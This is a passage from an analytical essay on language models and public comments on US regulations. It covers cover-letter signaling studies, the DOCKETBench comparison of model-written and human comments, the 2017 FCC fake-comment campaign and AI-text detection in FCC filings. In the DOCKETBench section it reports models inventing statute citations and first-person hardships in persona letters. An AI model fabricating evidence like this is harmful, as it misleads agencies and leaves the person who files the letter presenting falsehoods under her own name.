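People's additions to the draft seem to have mattered more. In Cui and colleagues' data, most applicants sent the tool's letter with little or no editing. Applicants were noticeably more likely to get a job offer when they spent longer editing than they usually did, though this may partly reflect people working harder on the jobs that suited them.

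For a comment, the equivalent of editing is adding one's own facts and position. Spangher and colleagues found that models asked to comment on a rule mostly repeat claims made by government and industry, so a group that leaves the facts and position to the model may end up making its opponents' case. Models have thus made it easier for any group to write a comment, but they have made it easier to write a good one only for groups that know what they want to say and have something to back it up.

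### What effort tells the reader

Legally, agencies judge comments by their content, not their authorship. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Will ChatGPT Break Notice and Comment for Regulations?* (2023) argued that AI drafting changes little because the agency must find and respond to the significant issues whatever tool the commenter used. Brookings notes that the Administrative Procedure Act requires only that a "person" submit the comment.

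But a long technical comment may inform officials, regardless of its content, by showing how much work went into it. The idea comes from *A Costly Signaling Theory of Hard Look Review* (Stephenson 2006), which applies it to agencies and courts. A costly signal is an action that reveals something about a person because anyone else would find it not worth the money or effort. Judges are rarely scientists, so they often can't tell whether an agency's technical explanation is right. Stephenson argues that they can still learn something from a thorough one, because an agency would not put that much work into explaining a rule it thought barely worthwhile.

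His example involves the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety. Suppose a limit on some pollutant would save between 0 and 20 lives a year. OSHA knows the true number, but to the court every number in that range is equally likely. OSHA thinks the rule is worth having if it saves more than 12 lives, and the court would want 18. If OSHA simply issues the rule, the court can infer that the true number lies between 12 and 20. That range averages 16, so the court would strike the rule down.

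Now suppose that OSHA also compiles a detailed record, and that the court can see roughly what the work cost. If it cost OSHA as much as saving four lives is worth to the agency, OSHA would have done it only if the rule saved at least 16 lives. The rule therefore saves between 16 and 20 lives, with an average of 18, so the court upholds it without having understood the record.

This works only if OSHA's and the court's goals are similar enough that a rule OSHA values highly is more likely to be one the court would approve of. The court must also be able to estimate the effort from what Stephenson calls the document's "polish, thoroughness, detail, complexity, raw length". A language model can now produce all five at very little cost.

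Stephenson did not test the theory, and he admits that judges and officials don't describe their work this way, though he thinks they may follow the same logic intuitively. He also mentions Jason Scott Johnston's earlier suggestion that a company's lobbying can signal how much a rule would cost it. *A Busier Government, Not a Better One* (Broughel 2026) applies the reasoning to comments. A substantive comment used to require deep knowledge and perhaps a lawyer, so filing one suggested that the sender had something at stake and something worth saying. If a company pays $100,000 for an engineering study of a proposal, it presumably expects the study to save it more than that. Officials can infer this without checking the study's equations, and they may also guess that the company is ready to sue.

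### When effort no longer shows

Broughel worries about what economists call a market for lemons. Buyers who can't tell good used cars from bad ones will pay only an average price, so owners of good cars stop selling. Likewise, if officials can't tell an informed comment from a padded one, they may discount all comments, and knowledgeable people will have less reason to write.

Something like this has happened to cover letters. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, also studied Freelancer.com. Before language models, a letter that was one standard deviation better tailored to the job helped an applicant as much as bidding $26 less, on a site where bids ran from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to care, because applicants who put in more effort also tended to do the job better. Once models were in wide use, employers gave tailored letters much less weight, and the letters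 no longer predicted good work. Galdin and Silbert then simulated a market in which employers could learn nothing from letters. In that simulation, employers hired the ablest fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

Cui and colleagues found that after the letter-writing tool arrived, the link between a well-tailored letter and an employer's reply fell by 52%, and by more among experienced employers. Employers relied more on the site's reputation scores, whose link with replies rose by 22%. The study found no change in total hiring or wages, but it notes that the shift could favour established workers over newcomers. If officials react in the same way, they will pay more attention to names they already know, which would put a tenants' group filing its first comment at a disadvantage.

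Officials may instead ask for better evidence. In *The “Inequality of Arms” Problem*, the British lawyer Etherington (2026) advises regulators to give less weight to style and more to documents made at the time of the events, and to ask people directly when a claim is unclear. That would help a tenant who kept a dated log of heating failures.

It is unclear how quickly any of this will happen. Experienced employers adjusted within months, but *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) reports that people still form overly good impressions of others from their written messages, even though AI writing is common. Agency staff read comments for a living, so they are probably more like the experienced employers.

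The comparison with hiring also has limits. An employer usually picks one applicant, whereas an agency can accept every good point it receives. The law does not let an agency dismiss all comments because some may be machine-made, while an employer is free to ignore a letter. Agency staff can also check a claim about filter costs, at least in principle, but an employer can't easily check a stranger's diligence.

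If the effort put into a comment stopped being a signal of need, officials would lose some useful information. But poorer groups may not miss the signal much, because it measured money as well as need. A landlords' association will spend $100,000 on a comment if it expects to save $150,000. Tenants who would go without heating for a week each winter can't spend that, however much they care. Effort was also a poor guide when the sender wanted something the agency shouldn't care about, such as keeping competitors out of a market.

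### Data, contacts and lawsuits

AI drafting could widen the gap because a model can't supply a company's own cost records, an engineer to vouch for them, acquaintances at the agency, or a law firm ready to sue. Tran and colleagues found that businesses cite less evidence than other groups in letters of the same length, but this is a weak objection because citations leave out a company's unpublished data.

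A better objection is that poorer groups have private information too. Farina and Newhart call it situated knowledge, meaning what people know from living or working with the problem. Some borrowers commenting on the mortgage rule wrote that lenders had refused to restructure their loans because they had miscalculated the home's value, an error the borrowers discovered too late. The proposal did not require lenders to disclose the calculation, and the final rule did, though Farina and Newhart don't show that the comments caused the change. When the Department of Transportation proposed making airport check-in machines accessible, national disability organisations strongly supported it. Some disabled travellers disagreed, because they wanted more staff to help them and feared that better machines would lead to staff cuts.

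Such knowledge is valuable, but someone has to collect it. An agency would struggle to dismiss two hundred borrowers' stories backed by dates and loan documents, whereas a single story is only an anecdote. Collecting them takes phone calls and visits, and a model can do only part of that work. A model also does not get the borrowers a meeting before the agency writes its proposal, or money for a lawsuit afterwards.

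It is harder to judge whether models mainly multiply the output of those who already have the scarce resources. The cover letters written with the Freelancer.com tool suggest the opposite, since the weakest writers gained most. Similarly, a tenants' group filing its first good letter would gain much more than a trade association that already files thorough ones. But that tool made up only for weak writing. A well-resourced actor may also have data and specialists that it never had time to use on every provision of every rule, so faster drafting would let it raise more points per letter and comment on rules it used to skip.

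Stephenson's theory implies that the richer side might not benefit for long. He predicts that an agency which gets better at producing impressive records will gain only until courts notice and start to expect more from it. If officials treat comments the same way, a trade association's extra forty pages will soon stop impressing them. But those pages could still hurt the tenants' group, whose plain four-page letter would look careless by the new standard.

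### Limited reading time

Agencies complained about long comment letters well before chatbots existed. The law professor Thomas McGarity, whom Stephenson quotes, wrote in 1992 that regulated companies hire consultants and lawyers to launch "blunderbuss attacks on every detail" of a rule's legal and technical basis. Language models make this form of information capture cheaper.

Etherington reports that several British regulators have seen a marked increase in long, sophisticated submissions written with AI, many of which add little new evidence. Some misquote legislation or cite invented authorities, and staff have to check them all. The submissions mostly concern complaints and disciplinary cases, not proposed rules, but rulemaking agencies face the same problem because they also have to properly consider arguments that a chatbot can produce in minutes.

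Etherington answers that regulators need to respond only to points that matter for the decision. American agencies, too, must answer only significant comments. But staff have to read a point before they can decide that it is insignificant, and a court could strike down the rule if they decide wrongly.

The GW Regulatory Studies Center was reassured by the technical limits on regulations.gov. In 2023, web form users had to pass a test meant to keep out bots, and organisations that filed in bulk could send at most 500 comments an hour with each access key. Even so, one key could send 12,000 comments a day, or 720,000 in a 60-day comment period. The limits also don't restrict length, since a 300-page letter counts as one submission.

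The assumption that reading time is fixed may also fail because agencies can use models too. If software can reliably pick out the significant points in a long docket, extra pages will do much less harm. If it misses unusual or badly expressed points, the harm will fall mostly on newcomers.

### A worked example

In an invented case, a federal housing agency proposes to give landlords of subsidised buildings ten days instead of three to repair broken heating. The proposal and its cost analysis run to 265 pages, about as long as those for the truck recorders. A landlords' trade association supports the longer deadline but wants several provisions loosened further, and a tenants' group opposes it. The association can spend 300 hours on the rule, and the tenants' group has 60 volunteer hours.

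Each side first has to find and interpret the proposal. It can then make as many points as its remaining hours allow. Each point is a four-page objection to one provision, and making it involves gathering evidence, drafting the text and following up with the agency.

| Hours needed | Trade association | Tenants' group |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the proposal | 2 | 6 |
| Interpreting it | 28 | 40 |
| Gathering evidence, per point | 8 | 10 |
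| Drafting, per point | 8 | 12 |
| Following up, per point | 2 | 2 |

Without language models, the association has 270 hours left after finding and interpreting the proposal. Each point takes it 18 hours, so it makes 15 points. The tenants' group has 14 hours left and needs 24 to make one point, so it files nothing.

Suppose models cut drafting to one hour per point for both sides, including time to check the text. A point then takes the association 11 hours and the tenants 13. The association makes 24 points and the tenants one. If models also cut the time needed to interpret the proposal by three quarters, the association makes 26 points and the tenants three.

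The comments total 116 pages. Suppose the agency's staff can study only 80 pages carefully. Without models, they could read everything, because the association's 15 points filled only 60 pages. Now the result depends on how they choose what to read.

| Situation | Association's points | Tenants' points |
|---|---|---|
| No language models | 15 | 0 |
| Cheaper drafting | 24 | 1 |
| Cheaper drafting and interpreting | 26 | 3 |
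| Same, 80 pages read, equal share of each letter | 18 | 2 |
| Same, 80 pages read, likeliest plaintiff first | 20 | 0 |
| Same, 80 pages read, shortest letter first | 17 | 3 |

Whether the gap narrows depends partly on how one measures it. Cheaper drafting increases the association's lead from 15 points to 23, but it also lets the tenants, who would otherwise make no points, make one that the agency may have to answer. That point could matter more than the association's nine extra points, which are probably its weakest, since it would have made its best ones anyway. If interpreting also gets cheaper, the lead stays at 23 points, but the ratio of the association's points to the tenants' falls from 24:1 to about 9:1.

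Help with drafting alone is also useful only if the tenants have enough time to interpret the proposal. With 45 hours instead of 60, they would run out of time an hour before they finished interpreting it, so faster drafting wouldn't help them. With faster interpreting, they would still manage two points. This is a reason to expect more from models that explain proposals than from models that write letters. When both tasks are faster, the tenants spend 10 of the 13 hours on each point gathering evidence, so any further help would have to reduce that time.

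Limited reading time can erase the tenants' gain. If staff begin with the commenter most likely to sue, the tenants are back at zero and the association has gained five points. If they begin with the shortest letter, the tenants keep all three points. The example also favors the tenants by assuming that they hear about the proposal.

### What real dockets should show

If either argument is right, agencies will receive more comments, and those comments will be longer and more varied in wording, so these changes can't show which argument is right. The arguments differ on who sends the extra text and what the agency does with it.

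| Where to look | If cheap drafting narrows the gap | If it widens the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Who comments on ordinary rules | More rules draw a technical submission from a tenants' group, union or small firm | The same organisations comment, on more rules than before |
| Supported points per letter | Newcomers catch up with industry | Industry's lead grows |
| Agency replies | Newcomers' points draw replies as often as before, even in long dockets | Newcomers' points draw fewer replies as dockets grow |
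| Changes to the rule | More changes rest on facts that newcomers supplied | Changes still follow private data, meetings and the threat of a lawsuit |

A third possibility, which Coglianese's findings make quite likely for many rules, is that the median docket hardly changes and the extra text goes to a few famous dockets.

If a comment's length and polish no longer signal effort, they should predict which comments get a reply less well than they used to. The effect on the gap depends on what replaces them. Replies based on the sender's name would favour established organisations, while replies based on records that staff can check would help anyone who kept good records.

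These predictions are hard to test because few commenters say whether they used a model. Researchers can compare dockets from before and after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, but the rules and the administrations writing them also change over time. Comparing the median rule would be better than comparing the average, which one or two famous dockets can distort.

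## What language models write when asked to comment on a rule

Real dockets rarely show which commenters used a model, so researchers can give a model an old proposal, ask it for comments, and compare its comments with the ones people sent. Spangher and colleagues did this in November 2026 with a test called DOCKETBench, built from the DOCKET comments.

### How DOCKETBench works

The researchers kept dockets whose proposals had 5 to 100 provisions and had drawn at least three different claims about particular provisions. A claim might be that a 30-day deadline is too short for small manufacturers. The final set had 558 dockets from 19 departments and agencies, with 22,837 provisions and 43,371 different claims by real commenters. It leaves out very long rules and the many rules that drew no useful comment.

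DOCKETBench tested three OpenAI models (gpt-4o-mini, gpt-5-mini and gpt-5) and two from Meta (Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B). For each docket, the model received a summary list of the proposed provisions, without the agency's reasons or cost analysis. The prompt asked which comments members of the public were likely to submit, and told the model to consider industry, advocacy groups, individuals and legal experts. The benchmark therefore measures how well a model predicts what the public will write, not how well it can argue for one person who knows what she wants.

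Software paired each claim a model made with the three most similar human claims in the same docket. Then gpt-4o-mini labelled each pair "same", "related", "different" or "opposing", and only "same" counted as a match. A person who checked 52 pairs without seeing the labels agreed with 86.5% of them.

The two main scores are precision, the share of a model's claims that some person also made, and recall, the share of human claims that the model also made. Suppose people made ten different claims about the invented heating rule, and a model wrote eight, two of which matched human ones. Its precision would be 25% (two of eight) and its recall 20% (two of ten). If it wrote 24 claims and six matched, its precision would still be 25% but its recall would be 60%, so a high recall may just mean that a model wrote a lot.

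### How far the claims overlap

The table gives the results for the plain prompt, averaged over the dockets.

| Model | Model's claims that a person also made (precision) | People's claims that the model also made (recall) |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 20.5% | 27.0% |
| gpt-5-mini | 19.6% | 40.4% |
| gpt-5 | 18.1% | 37.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 30.3% | 33.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.1% | 35.1% |

Precision ranged from 18% to 30%, and gpt-5, the most capable of the five models, scored lowest. Llama-3.3-70B scored highest, possibly in part because Spangher and colleagues had also used that model to extract the claims from the real comments, so the two sets of claims may share its phrasing.

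Most of the unmatched claims were on topic. Depending on the model and prompt, 55–63% of claims raised a new point about a subject that people had commented on, and another 8–17% resembled no real claim at all. DOCKETBench can't show whether those claims were any good. An agency must answer a significant point even if only one person makes it, and the median provision that people commented on drew only two comments, so a claim could be significant even though no commenter made it. Spangher and colleagues also don't report how often one commenter's claims match those of the others, so it is hard to know how low 18% precision is.

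Models commented on 78–99% of the provisions in a docket, while all the human commenters together addressed 46%. With the plain prompt, gpt-5-mini typically wrote about 46 claims whether a rule had drawn a handful of human claims or thousands. Someone reading such a draft would not learn which of forty provisions matters to her, which is one of the hardest things for a newcomer to find out. If she filed it unedited, agency staff would have to look through points on nearly every provision to see whether any was significant.

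The models matched real comments much better in form than in content, which sometimes had little in common with what people wrote. Spangher and colleagues found that 65–82% of the argument types and stylistic features the models used also appeared in real comments on the same docket.

### Suggesting changes instead of opposing

Spangher and colleagues also sorted claims by what the commenter wanted and by the kind of argument. They give these figures for gpt-5-mini only.

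| Share of claims | gpt-5-mini | People |
|---|---|---|
| Want the provision modified | 85.9% | 43.8% |
| Oppose it | 5.1% | 30.4% |
| Support it | 2.2% | 12.2% |
| Argue about procedure | 60.3% | 15.7% |
| Argue from technical matters | 16.9% | 22.1% |
| Argue from economics | 5.1% | 13.6% |
| Argue from values | 4.5% | 26.6% |
| Argue from experience | 0.8% | 5.8% |

A typical procedural claim is that a provision is unclear or gives too little detail about implementation. Software assigned these labels, and the person who spot-checked other parts of the project had not yet checked them. Still, moderate labelling errors could hardly explain gaps this large.

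Spangher and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the formal language of a proposed rule leads a model to write like lawyers and agency staff. A simpler explanation is that the models received only summaries of the provisions, so they could write comments requesting clearer definitions but could not dispute cost estimates they had not been given.

Shapiro found that agencies grant such requests more readily than requests for a different policy. But they are little help to someone who wants the rule dropped.

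### Which groups the models agree with

To find out which commenters the models' comments agreed with, the researchers looked only at pairs in which a model and a real commenter made a point about the same thing, and calculated the share that agreed. The table shows this share for the plain prompt. The last row compares randomly chosen real commenters with others in their docket, and a dash marks a group with too few pairs.

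| Commenter | Government bodies | Industry | Advocacy groups | Labour unions | All groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 68% | 59% | 56% | 38% | 57% |
| gpt-5-mini | 65% | 60% | 55% | 48% | 58% |
| gpt-5 | 66% | 68% | 62% | 61% | 66% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 47% | 44% | 44% | 26% | 43% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68% | 55% | 49% | 46% | 53% |
| People | – | 77% | 71% | – | 75% |

Four of the five models agreed most with government bodies, meaning commenters such as state agencies, while gpt-5 agreed slightly more with industry. Every model agreed least with unions except Llama-3.1-8B, which agreed least with expert organisations (40%).

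About half of the unions' deficit comes from the subject of their claims. Three quarters of union claims were about safety, compared with 14% of other groups' claims, and the models agreed with 45% of safety claims but 62% of procedural ones. For 18% of the real claims on which a model took a side, it also argued both for and against the same point. This happened twice as often with union claims (33%) as with other groups' claims.

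This does not show that models are harder on unions than people are. That conclusion appears in the study's main text, but the opposite conclusion in its appendix has better support. When the study compared claims from different dockets at the same agency, human commenters agreed with unions 14% of the time and with other groups 23–36% of the time. The most direct test would compare many union claims with other human claims in the same docket, but the study had only six such pairs.

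The percentages are not very reliable. When Spangher and colleagues had four other models recheck a sample, the models confirmed only 18–33% of the "opposing" labels and changed most of the rest to "related". But when two of the models then relabelled all the pairs, unions still ranked lowest.

Across all the runs, each group's share of the matched claims was within about 4% of what one would expect if the matches fell on commenters at random, so it also goes too far to conclude that models mostly make the claims that government and industry make. The models raised the unions' points about as often as other groups' points, but they were more likely to take the opposite position on them.

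### Personas, examples and retrieved facts

An obvious remedy is to tell the model whom it is writing for. Spangher and colleagues ran each model seven more times per docket, each time in a different role, or persona, such as a union focused on worker safety and job protection. Pooling the seven runs raised recall by 12–27 points, mainly because four of the five models wrote three to six times as many claims. Precision changed by at most 2.2 points.

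The personas changed the models' positions more than the subjects the models wrote about. Claims written in a group's persona matched that group's real claims only slightly more often than they matched other groups' claims. The positions were also odd. For example, gpt-5 agreed with real union claims 76% of the time when it wrote as a government body and 51% when it wrote as an individual.

Adding two real comments on other rules to the prompt as examples raised gpt-5's precision from 18.1% to 20.3% but lowered its recall from 37.8% to 29.0%. It barely changed gpt-5-mini's precision.

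Adding facts to the prompt helped more. Spangher and colleagues built a database of studies, statutes and figures from real comments on rules outside the test, and gave the model the three most relevant items for each provision. This raised gpt-5's precision to 24.7%, although its recall fell to 28.6%. The gain for gpt-5-mini was only 1.6 points. They conclude that models lack information more than instructions, which fits the figures for gpt-5. They did not test the case that matters most to a company, in which users supply their own records and state their own position. Those records and positions would probably help more than facts that other people had collected about other rules.

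Asking a model to cite legal authority without supplying any risks invented citations. In a side experiment, only 1.0% of the claims from the plain prompt cited a statute, compared with 15.9% of real claims. When told to ground their arguments in law, the models cited a statute in 85.8% of claims and case law in 40.4%, and Spangher and colleagues think these citations were probably invented. When given retrieved evidence, the models cited a statute in 26.4% of claims.

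### One fuel rule, three letters

The study also had models write full letters, and it prints several about a single docket on the Renewable Fuel Standard, which requires refiners and importers to put set amounts of biofuel, such as ethanol and biodiesel, into the country's fuel. In July 2017, EPA proposed amounts for 2018 that were mostly below the statute's targets and the previous year's amounts (EPA 2017).

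When assigned no persona, gpt-5 wrote as "a Midwestern small-business owner" who runs a delivery fleet and has long belonged to a credit union. Its list of provisions covered both the fuel rule and an unrelated proposal from another agency about how credit unions advertise, so gpt-5 invented someone with reason to care about both. The Federal Register (2017) had printed the end of the credit union proposal on the same page as the start of a later EPA notice about the fuel rule, and the researchers' software probably read the page as one document.

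The letter is competent. It argues that EPA's figure for biodiesel and similar fuels, 1.74% of the fuel supply, probably understates what producers can deliver, and supports this with a range for greenhouse gas savings from a well-known model at Argonne National Laboratory. The letter from the weaker gpt-4o-mini was less than half as long and said the industry supports "a significant number of jobs" without giving a number.

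The Iowa Renewable Fuels Association (2017), whose state then had 43 ethanol refineries and 12 biodiesel plants, wrote a real letter on the same side. It asked EPA to require 2.75 billion gallons of biodiesel and similar fuels in 2019 instead of the proposed 2.1 billion. It argued that stronger blends sell all year even in a cold climate, citing state tax data that showed the average biodiesel blend sold in Iowa had risen from 3.1% in 2010 to 12.3% in 2016. It pointed out that the proposal had invited comments on lowering the requirements at least a dozen times and never on raising them. It also reported, based on its own confidential survey, that Iowa plants would add more than 500 million gallons of ethanol capacity between 2016 and 2018.

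A model given the whole proposal could have counted those invitations, and it could have used the tax data if someone had found them, but only the association had the survey.

In the oil industry's letter, AFPM and API, two trade associations for refiners and oil and gas companies, based their argument on the word "domestic". The statute lets EPA reduce the required amounts if there is "inadequate domestic supply", and EPA had been counting imported biofuel as part of that supply. The associations argued that "domestic" allowed EPA to ignore imports and so cut the requirements further. They tailored the argument to a federal appeals court ruling on the same clause from about a month earlier. They also supplied their own figures, which totaled 17.05 billion gallons, compared with EPA's 19.24 billion.

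In October, EPA published a notice that cited this letter from the associations and one from the refiner Valero, and asked for public comment on their reading of "domestic". According to GAO, EPA based the reductions in its final rule on a different power, which applies when production of cellulosic biofuel (made from plant fibre) falls short.

The associations' argument about "domestic" drew only on public documents. The provisions that gpt-5 received gave percentages but not the wording of the waiver clause, so they gave it no basis for the same argument. A current model might well find the argument if it had the statute, the court ruling and the full proposal. That would be hard to test, though, because the letters have been public since 2017 and the models may have seen them in training.

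The invented biographies are more worrying than the missing arguments. Writing as an individual, gpt-5-mini said that after the local biodiesel plant cut shifts, "I saw friends and cousins pick up second jobs or leave town." The prompts for full letters asked for a comment "as a real member of the public would" write it, so the model was doing what the researchers asked. But a person who files such a letter under her own name gives the agency false evidence of a kind that officials have reason to value. She may not notice the invented details if she edits as little as most applicants on Freelancer.com did.

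### When people write with a model

No published experiment seems to have had people write comments on a proposed rule with and without a model's help. The closest evidence comes from petitions. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) compared 203 petitions written before a website offered an AI writing tool with 214 written afterwards. Average scores rose from 2.73 to 3.43 for writing quality and from 2.46 to 3.12 for persuasiveness, but the petitions were no more successful. Better-written petitions tended to be more successful before the tool was introduced, but that link weakened or reversed afterwards.

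Different people wrote the earlier and later petitions, so the tool may not be the only cause. A petition needs supporters, but a comment can succeed with one argument that the agency can't dismiss. Better prose should therefore matter even less for a comment, unless it makes a good argument easier to find.

Newer models could be much better at commenting on rules than those tested in DOCKETBench. The strongest model tested, gpt-5, dates from 2025 and ran on a low reasoning setting, and far more capable models were available by December 2026. Newer models might still score no higher, because a model would lose precision for finding a real flaw that every human commenter had missed.

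A better model can't supply the user's own position and experience. A tenant who pastes the heating proposal into a chatbot and asks for a comment will probably get a polished letter that asks for clarification of most provisions, even if she thinks the whole idea is wrong. She would do better to begin with the dates when her heating failed, the provision that worries her and what she wants done about it. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* proposes that agencies offer a chatbot, which could help by answering questions about her circumstances, pointing her to the relevant parts of the record and helping her frame her comment "in terms the agency must address". But if it writes like gpt-5-mini, it may turn an objection about fairness into one about definitions.

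A trade association loses much less to these defaults. It can give a model its existing position, private data and years of past letters, use the model mainly for drafting, and have its lawyers check every citation. A union with injury logs and members willing to talk is in a similar situation if it states its demands at the start and reads the draft closely enough to catch any arguments for the employer's side.

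## AI-written text in filings at the Federal Communications Commission

Outsiders struggle to measure how often companies combine an AI model with their own data and lawyers, because the practice leaves few traces. One of the few attempts covers the FCC, which regulates telephone, broadcast and satellite services. The FCC's 2017 docket on repealing net neutrality is the main reason people came to fear a flood of machine-made comments.

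### Who paid for the fake comments of 2017

In May 2021 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, reported that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments in that docket were fake, about twice her office's earlier count (Arbel 2021, Associated Press). An industry group called Broadband for America had spent $4.2 million to generate more than 8.5 million of the fake comments, according to The Republic's *NY AG*, or about 50 cents each. The group, backed by AT&T, Comcast and Charter, aimed to give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal, as quoted in Fierce Network's *NY AG accuses broadband companies of fueling fake net neutrality comments*.

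The group paid lead generators, firms that collect people's contact details for marketers, to find supporters. Three of the firms, Fluent, Opt-Intelligence and React2Media, submitted fake comments instead and later agreed to pay $4.4 million in penalties and forfeited profits. Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign* reports that the New York attorney general's office found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud.

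The industry was paying for names, since a form letter costs nothing to copy. Cheaper prose would have saved it little money but made the copies harder to spot. Only about 800,000 of the comments were unique, according to *Fraudulent Malattributed Comments in Agency Rulemaking*. In the month James published her findings, Farrell and Schneier argued in *Grassroots' Bot Campaigns are Coming* that investigators had caught the scheme because it was crude, and that AI would soon produce genuine-seeming comments in bulk.

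### What the Technology Policy Institute counted

The Technology Policy Institute, a think tank, checked two FCC dockets for a flood of AI-written comments and published the result on February 5, 2026, as *AI Isn’t Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)*. One docket concerned the move from old telephone networks to internet-based ones, and the other a rewrite of the licensing rules for satellites and ground stations. The Institute's Nathaniel Lovin ran every comment through Pangram, a commercial detector that estimates from a passage's wording how likely it is that AI wrote it. The post opens with a disclosure that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote it from prompts by Scott Wallsten, the Institute's president.

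| | Telephone networks | Satellite licensing |
|---|---|---|
| Comments | 61 | 83 |
| Passages scored | 972 | 919 |
| Passages flagged as AI-generated | 45 (4.6%) | 11 (1.2%) |
| Comments scoring above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Comments labelled fully AI-generated | 1 | 1 |

Pangram labelled 131 of the 144 comments (91%) fully human. Of the other 13, nine scored 0.35 or less. The Institute does not give the filing dates. The FCC proposed the satellite rules in October 2025, and a filing from another think tank, ITIF's *Comments to the FCC Regarding Space Modernization for the 21st Century* (2026), is dated January 20, so the comments on those rules come from that autumn and winter.

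The Institute concluded that AI-generated comments were "not yet a significant problem" in dockets like these. That is a safe conclusion about flooding, because sixty-one comments are too few to flood a docket, whether or not AI wrote them. The Institute expected flooding mainly in dockets where campaigns use volume to imitate popular support, as the AI-assisted campaigns against clean-air rules in California did.

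It is much less clear what the figures mean for the influence gap. Most commenters in both dockets were companies, trade groups and advocacy organisations, but the Institute gives no rates by type of filer, so industry cannot be compared with individuals. Of the two fully AI-generated comments, one came from an individual and the other was a document titled "Advancing the All-IP Transition", whose author the post does not identify.

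The Institute's figure of nine per cent is low compared with the web as a whole. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates, from a sample of more than five million pages, that nearly 25% contained AI-generated text by August 2026, with much lower shares on government and university sites. But unlike the Institute's figure, this estimate corrects for detector errors.

### How a detector scores a passage

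Pangram's developers trained it on human writing and on AI writing they generated themselves, so it has learned which word choices and sentence patterns tend to separate the two. It has no other information about where a text came from.

The Institute does not name the version of Pangram it used, but version 3.1 had come out on January 16. *Pangram 3.1* (Emi, Thai and colleagues, 2026), the company's own description, explains that the software splits a long document into overlapping windows and scores each one. Where neighbouring windows disagree, it rescans the area with smaller windows to find the boundary between human and AI text. It then merges neighbouring sentences with similar scores. It cannot separate stretches much shorter than 75 words, so it misses a single human sentence inside an AI-written paragraph.

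Each window of text gets a score from 0, for no AI help, to 1, for wholly AI-generated text. A score of 0.5 means that the passage looks like text a model has moderately reworked. It doesn't mean there is a 50% chance that a model wrote the passage, or that a model wrote half the words.

A detector can flag a person's writing as a model's, which is a false positive, or take a model's writing for a person's, which is a false negative. Early tools produced far too many false positives. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, describes a test in which seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of 91 English essays by non-native speakers. Pangram's makers report no false positives on the same essays, and they tune the software so that a false positive is five times less likely than a false negative.

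Independent tests have found that the AI-text detector Pangram produces few false positives. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) ran a later version of Pangram on 5,000 abstracts of scientific papers published before ChatGPT existed, and it flagged one as AI-written. They also had 23 models rewrite 400 abstracts each. Pangram misclassified 6.5% of GPT-5's rewrites as human writing and 79.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, which Meta released in August 2026.

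Nakajima and Mizuno also trained their own detectors to see why this happens. A detector trained only on a company's earlier models usually worked on the next one but sometimes failed badly, as when it caught 3.8% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. These failures occurred where a new model's vocabulary differed most from its predecessors'. Running 23 detectors together, one for each model, caught nearly all the AI text but falsely flagged about one in eight human-written abstracts.

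The missed share also varied by field, from 26.5% in the social sciences to 45.2% in the health sciences. If Pangram missed AI-assisted FCC comments at similar rates, the true number would be about 18 to 24 rather than the 13 it flagged, or between one in eight and one in six. This estimate is rough because the miss rates come from abstracts, not letters to the FCC. Pangram could also have flagged comments written by people. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that Pangram rarely labels human essays "AI" but makes many more mistakes when its "mixed" label is also counted, and 11 of the Institute's 13 comments were labeled "mixed". None of the human test sets that Pangram's makers list consists of legal or regulatory filings.

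### Embratel's letter, passage by passage

The Institute looked closely at one comment, from the Brazilian satellite operator Embratel TVSAT. Pangram gave the comment an overall score of 0.35 and split it into 17 windows, which the table lists in reading order.

| Window | Subject | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cover page and table of contents | 0% |
| 2 | Table of contents | 0% |
| 3 | Summary and company background | 4% |
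| 4 | Foreign ownership | 2% |
| 5 | Foreign ownership | 1% |
| 6 | Deadlines for building a system | 3% |
| 7 | Surety bonds | 3% |
| 8 | Changes to bonds and licence terms | 26% |
| 9 | Two-degree spacing | 54% |
| 10 | Reporting and disposal of old satellites | 56% |
| 11 | US contact requirements | 67% |
| 12 | Default service rules | 25% |
| 13 | Coordination between operators | 59% |
| 14 | Exemptions for existing systems | 56% |
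| 15 | Reporting of orbital data | 42% |
| 16 | Numbered proposals on orbital data | 79% |
| 17 | Final considerations | 53% |

The first seven windows scored 4% or less, and seven of the last nine scored above 50%. The Institute inferred that lawyers who knew satellite licensing had written the substantive core of the letter themselves and used AI to help with "the more formulaic sections". It compared this with how lawyers have long used templates, old filings and junior colleagues.

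The scores fit that account, but it seems to misjudge which parts of the filing are central and which are formulaic. Three of the first seven windows are front matter and a summary. The later ones deal with how close together satellites may sit above the equator, how operators avoid interfering with each other, and how they should report their satellites' positions. These are engineering questions on which an operator knows things the agency may not. The FCC did not treat them as routine. In July, its *Space Modernization for the 21st Century* (2026) settled the rules on bonds but asked for another round of comments on two-degree spacing and orbital data.

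Other ways of writing the filing would produce similar scores. Embratel's engineers might have sent notes that a model turned into paragraphs, in which case the technical content is entirely theirs. Someone might have drafted the later sections in Portuguese and translated them with software, which Pangram counts as light AI assistance. Part of the pattern could also be error. The highest score, 79%, is for a numbered list, and Pangram's makers warn that lists and templated writing are more prone to false positives. They also recommend other file formats over PDFs, which the software may misread.

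The number of windows counted as AI-generated also depends on the cut-off. The Institute's chart uses that label for every window above 50%. Pangram (2026) published score bands with a new version in May, which reserve the label for scores of 0.75 and above and describe scores from 0.5 to 0.75 as "moderately AI-assisted". On those bands, only the numbered list would count as AI-generated, and six windows would count as moderately assisted. The company rescaled its scores for that version, so the bands may not fit January's figures exactly.

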